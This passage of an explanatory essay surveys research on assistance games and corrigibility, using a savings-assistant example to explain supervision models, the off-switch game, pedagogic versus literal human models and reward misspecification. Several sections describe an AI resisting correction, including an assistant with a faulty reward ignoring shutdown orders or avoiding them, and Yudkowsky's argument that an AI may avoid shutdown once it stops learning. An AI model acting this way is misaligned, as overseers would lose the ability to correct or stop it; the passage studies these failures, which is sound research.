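When the scope is unclear, the assistant can ask. "Use APA for this report" shouldn't affect the next report, but "Make it like last time" may need a question if several earlier documents fit. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) included 12 test cases that called for asking the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to ask in six to eight of them, depending on the prompt, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B in zero to four. With so few cases, these numbers are only a rough guide.

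### A long horizon and no description

"From now on, you decide about my savings" sets a long horizon. If the assistant makes one decision a month for ten years, H is 120. Friday's deposit then has less than 1% of the weight in the guide's formula, and the rest falls on the assistant's later choices. But the instruction doesn't name a good action or describe what the principal values. In the mushroom setting, a tourist who heard only "From now on, you decide" would pick at random and average 0 points per patch, compared with 1.28 after "Green is worth 2".

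A bare request to take over a task therefore gives little information for the many later choices it covers. This is an inference from the model, because Sumers and colleagues didn't give participants the option of choosing such a request. Their guide also knows what everything is worth and can always describe some of those values. A real principal may not know how much risk suits them, or may assume that the assistant already knows.

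The assistant does start out knowing more than the tourist did, since it knows that most people want to avoid large losses and pay low fees. But it won't know that this person plans to move abroad in two years, or refuses to invest in tobacco, unless they have said so.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, tested whether agents learn a user's lasting preferences before they need them. Eight models did everyday tasks for a simulated user, then acted alone while the user was offline. They made the right choice in 15–24% of the later tasks, compared with 83–97% when given the relevant preference. The scores were low partly because the researchers chose preferences that ran against what a helpful agent would assume. But the agents also rarely asked. Even when told they could ask about lasting preferences, six of the eight did so at most about once in seven sessions. When required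 to ask a question in every session, seven of the models complied, but only 6–10% of their questions uncovered a preference that later mattered.

The assistant at least knows from a hand-over request which subject to ask about. Before its first decision, it could ask when the principal might need the money and how large a loss they could live with. The answers would be relevant to all 120 decisions, whereas approval of a single transfer would mainly concern that transfer. The assistant could also shorten the horizon by sending a brief report before each monthly decision so the principal can correct it. Reading the reports would take some of the time the principal may have been trying to save.

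## When an assistant that infers does better than one that obeys

An assistant that interprets instructions will sometimes disobey them. Whether this helps the principal depends on how often they give bad orders and how well the assistant understands what they want. Milli and colleagues study this trade-off in a *supervision model*, where the principal orders an action in each round and the assistant either carries it out or does something else. As in an assistance game, the principal and assistant share a reward function that only the principal knows, but here the principal sometimes orders the wrong action.

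*Obedience* is the probability that the assistant follows the order. The *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward the assistant can expect from its own choice than from the order:

$$\Delta_n=\mathbb E\big[R(s_n,a_n)-R(s_n,o_n)\big].$$

Here *sₙ* is the situation in round *n*, *oₙ* is the order and *aₙ* is what the assistant does. A blindly obedient assistant always has an advantage of zero, so an assistant can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

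### Learning from orders that are sometimes wrong

Suppose the principal has money to deposit each month, in either an easy-access account or one that pays more interest. They always prefer the same kind, and the assistant initially gives the two preferences equal probability. The preferred account is worth 1 and the other 0. The principal orders the preferred one 80% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 1.4. The best assistant picks whichever kind the principal has ordered more often, counting the latest order, and follows the latest order if there is a tie.

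| Month | Order is right | Assistant's choice is right | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 84% |
| 5 | 80% | 94% | 81% |
| Long run | 80% | 100% | 80% |

The autonomy advantage reaches 0.14 by the fifth month and keeps rising towards 0.20. It can't exceed 0.20 because the principal makes a mistake in only 20% of months. Obedience falls towards 80%, the share of orders that are right. Milli and colleagues prove that both limits hold for any inferring assistant whose estimate of the reward function converges on the true one.

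The best assistant chooses the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior. Their first theorem shows that its autonomy advantage is never negative in any round, even the early ones. Obeying is always one of its options, so it departs from an order only when the principal's orders so far make another action look better. In the third month, there is still a 3% chance that it overrides a correct order because the first two were both mistakes.

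Another theorem states that the best assistant always obeys if and only if the principal is perfectly rational. If the principal never makes mistakes, the assistant can keep only the reward functions under which every order, including the latest, was the best action. The latest order is then best under all of them, so it is also best on average. If the principal does make mistakes, the assistant eventually learns enough to recognise some mistaken orders, and obeying them would lose reward.

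Less reliable principals eventually gain more from an assistant that infers, but they wait longer for it. A principal who orders the right account only 60% of the time would eventually gain 0.40 a month, but only about 0.05 in the third month. That is half what the more careful principal would gain that month, because the assistant learns less from each order about what the less reliable principal wants.

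### Missing features

These theorems assume that the assistant has the right model of the principal. Suppose instead that the principal never makes a mistake. They want easy access, but they refuse to use any bank that lends to tobacco companies, and in 20% of months this rules out the easy-access account. The assistant's model doesn't include tobacco. It sees the same mix of orders as before, 80% for one kind of account and 20% for the other, so it treats the less common orders as slips and eventually overrides all of them. It is then right in only 80% of months, while obedience would have been right in every month, so its autonomy advantage is −0.20.

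Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with ten possible actions. When the assistant's model lacked some of the features that mattered to the principal, the assistant disobeyed too often, and a blindly obedient one could earn more reward. When the model had extra, irrelevant features, the assistant obeyed more than it would have with the correct model but still eventually reached the maximum advantage. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. An assistant that allowed for ethical objections, even without knowing of any, would be slower to dismiss the unusual orders as slips.

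They also study an assistant that ignores its prior and adopts the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the reward function that makes the principal's orders most probable. This assistant obeys the first order whenever some reward function in its model would make the ordered action the best one. If any inferring assistant would obey that order, this one would too. It can also choose its actions without knowing β, the reliability of a noisily rational principal, whereas the Bayesian assistant's choices can change with β.

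In the first savings calculation, the Bayesian assistant took over everything when β was 3 but not when it was 1. A maximum-likelihood assistant would take over in both cases, because someone who wants a full transfer is always more likely to say the broad sentence than someone who doesn't. Milli and colleagues present this tendency to obey as a safety advantage. But when a person asks the assistant to take over, obeying isn't cautious, because it means taking control of all their savings.

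The same tendency can be used to test for missing features. During an initial *burn-in* period, the assistant obeys every order and also works out what it would have done if that order had been its first. If its model is adequate, this action should nearly always match the order. If they often differ, the assistant concludes that its model is probably missing something and stays obedient. In the simulations, a burn-in of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

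For example, suppose three accounts pay 1%, 2% and 3% interest and allow withdrawals after one, two and three months. If the assistant scores accounts by a weighted sum of interest and waiting time, the middle account scores halfway between the other two whatever the weights, so it can never be the single best choice. A principal who keeps ordering it probably cares about something this score doesn't capture.

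The test would miss the tobacco problem, because each of those orders makes sense on its own as a preference for access or interest. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes another way an assistant with a bad model could pass the test. The assistant might treat two different actions as one and always carry out the worse of them. For example, it might file a bank's instant-access and notice accounts under the same name and always open the notice account. It would predict the principal's orders perfectly during the burn-in and then go on opening the wrong account.

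### The off-switch game

In the supervision model, the principal always speaks before the assistant acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when an assistant would let the principal intervene at all. The assistant can act immediately, announce the action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the principal can let it go ahead or switch it off. The outcome is worth 0 if either of them switches the assistant off.

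Suppose the assistant is considering moving the matured deposit into an index fund. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the move is worth +10 to the principal and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. (This follows the two-outcome version of the game that Wängberg and colleagues (2017) analyse in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*.) Acting immediately has an expected value of

$$0.6\times10-0.4\times8=2.8.$$

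If the principal knows what the move is worth and never makes a mistake, they approve it when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The assistant gains 3.2 by asking because the veto removes the bad outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational principal is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could be good or bad.

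Now let the principal give the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the move is good or bad. Asking is worth

$$0.6\times10\,(1-\varepsilon)-0.4\times8\,\varepsilon=6-9.2\,\varepsilon.$$

This falls below 2.8 when ε exceeds about 35%, and the assistant then expects to do better by acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving badly, so an off switch within the toddler's reach would do more harm than good.

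They also derive a general formula for a bell-shaped belief about the action's value *U*, with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(*U*) be the probability that the principal approves an action worth *U*, and let *C* be the event that the principal overrules the assistant's best guess. Compared with the better of acting and switching itself off, asking gains the assistant

$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C).$$

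The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how strongly the principal's approval depends on the action's real value. The second term is what the assistant would lose if vetoes came at random.

The noisily rational model may overstate how safe it is to consult people. With β = 1, a principal would wrongly veto a move worth +10 only about once in 22,000 times, because mistakes become rarer in the model as the stakes rise. β would have to fall to about 0.07 before asking stopped helping. But a principal who misunderstands the fund's terms could easily make a large mistake.

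A designer can't solve this by making the assistant doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to ask but less useful, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from.

The guarantee also assumes that the game lasts only one round and that answering the assistant doesn't reduce the reward. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, change these assumptions one at a time. Suppose a game has 100 rounds, and one action is worth −1 and another is worth 1. If the assistant proposes the bad action and the principal tells it to shut down, the assistant does better by staying on and proposing the other action in the next round. Letting the principal answer "wait" solves this, because an order to shut down then implies that no other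 action is worth trying. The loss from answering is harder to avoid. An assistant that asked before picking up every mug would be safe but practically useless. In the savings example, if answering reduces the reward by more than 3.2, the assistant should act without asking, even when the principal is perfect.

### When the uncertainty runs out

As the assistant learns more, it has less reason to ask. This table keeps the payoffs at +10 and −8 and changes only how likely the assistant thinks the move is to benefit the principal.

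| Probability that the move is good | Act immediately | Ask a perfect principal | Error rate above which acting scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.80 | 6.00 | 35% |
| 90% | 8.20 | 9.00 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.8% |

When the assistant is 100% certain of what the principal wants, a perfect veto has no value to it and a slightly unreliable one is a hindrance. This is the problem of fully updated deference, in which the assistant learns nothing more from the principal's words.

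If the assistant has learnt the right thing, this may be fine. But suppose it is 99% sure when the evidence supports only 60%, and the principal makes mistakes 5% of the time. The assistant acts immediately and earns 2.8 on average, while asking would have earned 5.5.

Carey gives a more extreme example, in which a programming error makes the assistant certain of something false. An action gives the principal 2 points in half of all cases and takes away 50 in the other half, while a safe alternative always gives 1. In 10% of assistants, a reversed sign turns the loss of 50 into an expected gain of 54. Such an assistant takes the risky action whatever the principal says. The principal has a faulty assistant in a bad case 5% of the time, which lowers their average score by 2.5 points, more than all the other cases can add to it.

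Adding an option to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty assistant believes that continuing is better and ignores the order. If the designers hard-code the assistant to obey a shutdown order, the principal can get an average of 0.9. But if the assistant can avoid receiving the order, the principal again loses on average. Rewarding the assistant for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly.

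An AI system is usually called *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Carey tests these designs against the conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015, and shows that an error in the reward function can make them violate each condition. Milli and colleagues' first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a correct posterior.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. When people try to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour and then carries on. The post also reports an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues for the objection, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*.

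Russell replies that the AI could be certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every better reward function a prior probability of zero, which they should never do. If the prior excluded the exact truth but included a reward function that gave people 99.9% of the benefit, people would probably still do far better than on their own. He also argues that staying on to gather information is itself an action, so an uncertain AI should announce that it plans to stay on and allow a veto, unless doing so is guaranteed to be harmless.

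Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops gathering information when it no longer expects to learn anything useful, and that it may still be wrong then. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down now. He also thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to write would lead to values far from human ones. According to the post, their main disagreement is whether the AI could end up with a model of human wishes that further evidence can't correct.

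An assistant that infers can clearly fail if its designers leave out something the principal cares about. An assistant without a tobacco feature, for example, gives zero probability to the principal's real reward function, and no number of further orders will change that. Russell's point about near misses helps if the principal only mildly dislikes tobacco, but not if they would never knowingly support it. His strongest point is that the failure comes from the prior, not from uncertainty itself. But designers have to write the prior, and Carey argues that exact reasoning over every possible reward function is intractable, so they will have to use approximations, which may contain errors.

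*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has a robot learn preferences with machine-learning models, and similarly concludes that the robot has less reason to defer when it is too certain of what someone wants and knows that person is irrational. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an uncertain AI might not value learning, or might doubt that deferring would teach it people's actual preferences.

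Carey prefers a small module that developers can verify separately and that stops the system on command even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead uses a small set of separate reward functions and proves that they guarantee corrigibility in a one-round off-switch game. Under its definition, a switch works only if the assistant turns off when it waits and is then told to stop. Both proposals resemble the separate set of permitted actions because neither makes the principal's authority depend on the assistant's estimate of what the principal wants.

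### When the principal doesn't know everything

The original off-switch game assumes that the principal knows what the proposed action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the principal and the assistant different information. In the paper's example, a user wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is installed. The assistant knows only whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. The four combinations of operating system version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

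| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average payoff rises to 1.75, even though the user gives the same answers. This helps because legacy code can do little harm and works on version 1.0, where the user would have refused it.

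This assistant has the right goal and the user is perfectly rational, so the problem is different from Carey's. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, always deferring is again an optimal policy. In the example, it would only have to say which kind of code it has. But if the user gets more information, or the assistant can communicate more, without reaching that point, the best policy can be to defer less. In a variant with three system versions, letting the user see the full version number instead of just its first digit raises the best average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant asks less often. In other cases, letting the assistant send one extra message changes the best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

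An assistant that manages savings may know a fund's terms, while the principal knows that they plan to move abroad. If the assistant only asks "Shall I buy it?", its knowledge of the terms goes unused. If it explains the fees and withdrawal terms first, the principal can weigh them against their own plans, and the assistant has less reason to act alone. In the model, explanations take no time or effort and the principal understands them, but a real principal may not understand a long list of fund terms.

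### Assistance games on a larger scale

Most of these results come from games with a handful of actions. The house-building assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained with AssistanceZero shows that inference can also work when there are too many possible goals to list. A standard reinforcement-learning method failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed while it was still unsure about the house were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the finished house and the player's next moves, and uses those predictions to plan.

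Laidlaw and colleagues compared the AssistanceZero assistant with one they had trained to imitate a human expert, much as developers train language models on example answers. With a simulated player, the imitating assistant built about 3% of the house and the AssistanceZero assistant built 26%. Real players rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, the AssistanceZero assistant's at 3.1, and the human expert's at 4.0. The study didn't include an assistant that followed orders, so it doesn't measure the autonomy advantage directly.

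The experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues shows how much depends on the model of the human. A simulated player that was approximately noisily rational completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. It also predicted people's moves much less accurately than models that imitated them. The researchers therefore tested real players with an assistant trained alongside a different simulated player, which combined imitation and planning and completed 26% in three minutes. They also warn against an easier training method that rewards the assistant only for blocks it places itself, because the assistant could learn to stop the player from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

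*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for repeated games. Over many rounds, the human and the assistant together earn on average at least about 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

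This guarantee requires the human to follow a learning algorithm too, which real people won't do. It allows the human's preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what has happened in the game. Someone whose assistant invests their savings, for example, may well become more or less willing to take risks after seeing the results. The paper proves fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can respond in this way.

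## How a wrong model of the speaker misleads the assistant

An assistant can misunderstand its principal by leaving out a feature such as tobacco, but also by being wrong about how people express what they want. Some people choose their words and actions to show an assistant what they want, while others just do the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which kind of person an assistant should assume it is working with when it can't tell.

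### Grass and pavement

In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and has to work out from one demonstration whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is off limits, anyone giving the demonstration takes the pavement. If grass is allowed, the two routes are equally good, so a *literal human*, who simply does the task, takes each route half the time, while a *pedagogic human* always crosses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

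A *literal robot* applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the human is literal, and a *pedagogic robot* applies it on the assumption that the human is pedagogic. Suppose each robot starts at 50% and sees somebody take the pavement. The literal robot computes

$$P(\text{grass is fine}\mid\text{pavement})=\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1}=\frac13.$$

The pedagogic robot assigns zero probability to grass being fine, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if it were. If the human was literal and just happened to take the pavement, the robot may be certain of something false. A literal robot watching a pedagogic human makes a milder mistake, since it stays unsure when it could have been certain.

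Some invented payoffs show what these mistakes cost. Crossing the grass later is worth 10 if grass is fine and −10 if it isn't, and going round is worth 0. The robot can also ask first, which settles the matter but costs 2. After seeing somebody take the pavement, the literal robot does best to ask, while the pedagogic robot goes round without asking. Both cross after seeing somebody on the grass. If grass is fine half the time, the average payoffs are:

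| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Pedagogic human | 4.0 | 5.0 |

### The proof

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order in any game where the human and the robot share a payoff, although some may tie. Write *V* for the payoff, with one letter for the human and then one for the robot, P for pedagogic and L for literal. Then

$$V_{PP}\ \ge\ V_{PL}\ \ge\ V_{LL}\ \ge\ V_{LP}.$$

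Each step changes only one player:

1. The pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic human, so replacing it with the literal robot can't raise the payoff.
2. The pedagogic human adapts to the literal robot, so replacing them with a literal human can't raise the payoff either. This step doesn't require perfect teaching, only that trying to teach does no harm.
3. The literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal human, so replacing it with the pedagogic robot can't raise the payoff.

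Mistaking a teacher for a literal human is therefore never worse than mistaking a literal human for a teacher. The pedagogic robot can still be the better choice than the literal one. With the payoffs above, it earns more on average when more than half of the people it meets are teaching.

The literal robot and the pedagogic robot both infer a reward function from what people do, but the literal robot reads less into what they didn't do. Its name is a little misleading, because it doesn't just follow instructions word for word. The theorem therefore supports cautious inference over ambitious inference, but not blind obedience, since neither robot simply obeys.

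Suppose a principal puts a matured deposit into a savings account when they could have bought a share fund. A literal assistant treats this as weak evidence that they dislike shares. A pedagogic assistant reasons that someone comfortable with shares would have bought the fund to make that clear, so it rules out shares from then on.

### People who were trying to teach

To test the theory, Milli and Dragan used data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 online participants. Each participant moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the grid's three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned a bonus only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would see their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn the learner's points too.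 People in this teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly.

The robots then inferred each participant's reward function. As the theorem predicts, the literal robot did significantly better with the teaching group than the pedagogic robot did with the other group. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with the teaching group, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better in simulations where people followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the real participants must have differed from that model.

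Some people in the teaching group may not have been teaching. Only 70.0% of them fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one, whereas 89.7% of the other group fitted the literal model better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to put the literal robot ahead, so people probably also departed from the model in other, unidentified ways. These participants were demonstrating for a learner who would act later, and people who can watch an assistant respond might teach more predictably.

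### Better predictions, worse inferences

A more accurate model of people can help the assistant, but does not always. Inferring the horizon instead of assuming one helped in the mushroom experiment. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which people mix literal and pedagogic actions. It predicted the teaching group's behaviour far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model, but a robot that used it guessed no more accurately.

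They give a small example of how a model can predict people better but infer their wishes worse. In this version, three principals want quick access to their money and six want high interest. The last two columns show the probability each model assigns to a sentence, given the wish.

| Wish | Sentence | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Keep it handy" | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
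| Access | "Put it somewhere sensible" | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Interest | "Put it somewhere sensible" | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Interest | "Lock it away" | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each model's score is the product of the probabilities it assigned to what each of the nine people said. Model A scores (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033, which is four times as high as Model B's score of (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008.

To score the inferences, multiply together the probabilities that the assistant gives to each person's real wish after hearing them, starting from 50%. "Keep it handy" and "Lock it away" reveal the wish under either model, so only the three people who said "Put it somewhere sensible" make a difference. Model A leaves the assistant at 50% for each of them and scores (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model B makes it two-thirds sure that they want interest, which is right for two of the three, and scores (1/3)(2/3)² ≈ 0.148.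 (The paper prints the last factor as (2/3)³, a slip that would reverse the result.)

This example depends on a bad prior. Model A matches the frequencies exactly, and it does worse only because the assistant starts at 50% when two-thirds of these people want interest. Model B's mistake happens to offset that error. With the right prior, Model A would score 0.148 too.

Even when its prior is right, a model that is better at predicting what people say can be worse at inferring what they want. Suppose people say "please" equally often whatever they want. A model that badly misjudges how often they say it will predict their sentences poorly but infer their wishes just as well. Another model might get "please" right but confuse "soon" with "eventually", and so predict sentences better but infer wishes worse. To find out whether an assistant understands its principals, a designer therefore has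 to test it on cases where somebody already knows the wish.

### When assuming a teacher helps

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) found large gains from having a robot assume that the human is teaching it. In their simulated kitchen, only the human knows which recipe the pair should cook. In one case the human wants soup but the robot expects salad, and the human waits instead of adding spinach. If the robot assumes the human is teaching, it infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and it switches to soup. It never works this out if it assumes the human is acting without regard to what the robot might learn.

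With four recipes and β = 5, a human who taught and a robot that expected teaching cooked the right meal 97% of the time. A human who ignored the robot's inferences and a robot that interpreted the human literally did so 46% of the time. With β = 1, the rates fell to 29% and 24%.

These results are compatible with Milli and Dragan's theorem, in which the pedagogic pair also does better than the literal pair. Fisac and colleagues simulated humans who behaved as each robot expected, so they didn't measure what happens when the robot is wrong about the human. To decide between the two approaches, researchers would have to test both robots with the same real people and compare their rewards. The result would depend on how many people teach and whether they teach in the way the robot expects. Fisac and colleagues point out that pressing a blue button could mean "bring the blue object" or, if both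 the human and the robot expected it, "bring the red one".

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, raise a different objection to literal robots, which is that people can't always correct them in time. Their example uses building blocks, but the same arithmetic applies to savings. Suppose two deposits mature, and the principal wants either both in cash or one in cash and one in a fund. The principal places one deposit and the assistant then places the other. Someone who wants only cash has to start with cash, while someone who wants one of each can start with either. If the assistant's initial probability for "both in cash" is *b*, then a literal assistant that sees the principal choose cash raises it to

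$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b},$$

even if it assumes that the principal never makes mistakes. Starting from 20%, it reaches only 33%, so it buys the fund. If the principal had started with the fund, the assistant would have put the other deposit in cash. A principal who wants only cash therefore can't get it, whatever they do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*. In this example, it defeats the principal whenever *b* is below one third.

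A pedagogic assistant reasons that someone who wanted one of each would have started with the fund, because that choice is unambiguous. It therefore interprets a first choice of cash as "both in cash". If principals follow this convention, they all get what they want in one step without giving anything up.

But some people won't follow it. Suppose 20% of principals want only cash. The literal assistant is then right 80% of the time, whether or not people are teaching. The pedagogic assistant is always right with teachers but only 60% of the time with literal people, since half of those who want one of each happen to start with cash. So here too, the pedagogic assistant does better only if more than half of the principals teach.

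Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pedagogic robot gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is inaccurate. This is a good argument when people have learned how their assistant interprets them, but a weaker one for new users. The paper's tests were calculations on the block example, with no human participants. A principal who can speak can also get past the ceiling more easily by saying "both in cash".

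### Options the principal never considered

An assistant can also be wrong about the choice set, the options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

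Suppose a banking app lists two accounts, paying 0% and 1% interest, and the principal picks the one that pays 1%. The assistant initially thinks the principal is equally likely to want interest or to avoid it, as some people do for religious reasons. Each percentage point is worth +1 to someone who wants interest and −1 to someone who avoids it, and β = 1. The assistant's conclusion depends on which accounts it thinks the principal considered.

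| Accounts in the assistant's model | Probability that the principal wants interest |
|---|---|
| 0% and 1% (correct) | 73% |
| 0%, 1%, 2% and 3% | 27% |
| 1%, 2% and 3% | 12% |

In the last row, the principal seems to have picked the lowest rate available, so the assistant concludes that they are probably avoiding interest. The paper found a similar pattern in gridworlds. In all these cases, the robot's choice set contained a better option that the human didn't have. The robot's average loss, compared with a robot that knew the true choice set, was 0.23 when its set also included everything the human could have done and 2.06 when its set left out some of the human's real options.

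Extra options did no harm on average when the best option was also available to the human. The paper therefore suggests that designers err towards large choice sets. It also proves that the errors cancel out on average if the human would choose the same option from either set and the robot is as likely to mistake a small set for a large one as the reverse.

The second condition probably fails for savings, because an assistant can list hundreds of accounts while most people look at only a few. The table also shows that a large set can still mislead the assistant. Before inferring anything from the principal's choice of a 1% account, the assistant could ask whether the principal had looked at any others.

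### Small errors in the model

No model of human choice is exactly right, so reward learning is reliable only if small errors in the model lead to small errors about the reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that this can fail when actions vary continuously. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function the robot gets badly wrong. They construct this human by changing the predicted behaviour only at the exact actions in the demonstrations, a mismatch that is unlikely to arise by chance.

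They also prove a more encouraging result for cases where the data single out one reward function and a condition called *strong log-concavity* holds. Roughly, this condition means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters θ, curves downwards by at least some amount *c* everywhere. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\times(\text{error in the human model}),$$

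where θ* is the true value and θ̃ is the robot's estimate. The error in the human model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Halving that error halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily as its model of them moved from near-perfect play towards how they really played. But the robot had to infer only one number, and a principal's attitudes to risk, access and ethics would be much harder to infer.

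Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that two reward functions can be very close by Hong and colleagues' measure and still rank courses of action in opposite orders. Using a measure based on these rankings, they prove that the usual models can't guarantee a good result if there is even a tiny error in the observed behaviour, the assumed effects of actions, or the *discount rate*, which sets how much less people value later rewards.

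A wrong discount rate can mislead the assistant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reward function subtracts 1,000 points when the principal opens a fixed-term deposit and adds 1,053 a year later. For someone who values next year's points at 95% of this year's, the two amounts almost cancel, so they have practically no effect on behaviour. At 96%, opening a deposit gains about 11 points. An assistant that assumes 95% can't rule out this reward function from the principal's behaviour. If it later plans with the correct figure of 96%, it may recommend deposits for no good reason, and larger point values would make the mistake arbitrarily large.

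These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate prove that misleading reward functions exist, but a sensible prior would give very little weight to one this odd. They accept that restricting the set of possible reward functions might help, provided the set still includes the true one. In Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, small errors in the discount rate caused only small errors in the inferred reward.

An error in the rationality parameter, β, does less harm. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an assistant using the noisily rational model still ranks every course of action correctly if only β is wrong. Even if the model is wrong in other ways, the assistant can find the best course of action as long as people take the best action more often than any other. A model that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any error.

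In the first savings calculation, by contrast, the assumed β determined whether the assistant took over, because the assistant had heard only one sentence. The theorem assumes that the assistant has unlimited data and therefore knows how often the principal would choose each action in every situation.

### Wishes and mistakes look the same

However, even unlimited data about a person's behaviour isn't enough on its own to reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an assistant that already knows what a person would do in every situation. To find out what the person wants, it has to separate their reward function from their *planner*, the process that turns wishes into actions, biases included. But any reward function fits any behaviour, because it can always be paired with a planner that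 produces that behaviour.

Three explanations predict that someone will pay £200 into savings every month. The person may want to do exactly that and make no mistakes, want the opposite and get it wrong every time, or want nothing in particular and act purely from habit.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, all three explanations of the monthly payments are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account of the person, with their particular biases, is probably longer. Reversing both the wishes and the planner in that account produces one of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite. These results assume a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the claim about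 realistic accounts but do not prove it.

To help, an assistant has to choose between the explanations, because under one it should keep up the payments and under another it should stop them. The choice doesn't matter for prediction. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for predicting. According to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), a person's wishes and planner together contain more information than their behaviour does, but anyone who knew the planner could work out the wishes from the behaviour.

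The missing information has to come from what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, assumptions about wishes or planning that observation alone can't supply. The noisily rational model is one example, because it excludes a person who always does the opposite of what they want. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

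Asking the principal doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, since the answer is also behaviour. For "Yes, I want to keep saving" to be evidence that the principal wants to save, people who want to save must be more likely to say it than people who don't. That is usually a safe assumption for a direct question about a familiar choice, but designers still have to build it in.

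## What a request to hand over decisions is evidence of

People who want different things might all say "From now on, you decide about my savings", so the request is harder to interpret than a plain yes to a direct question.

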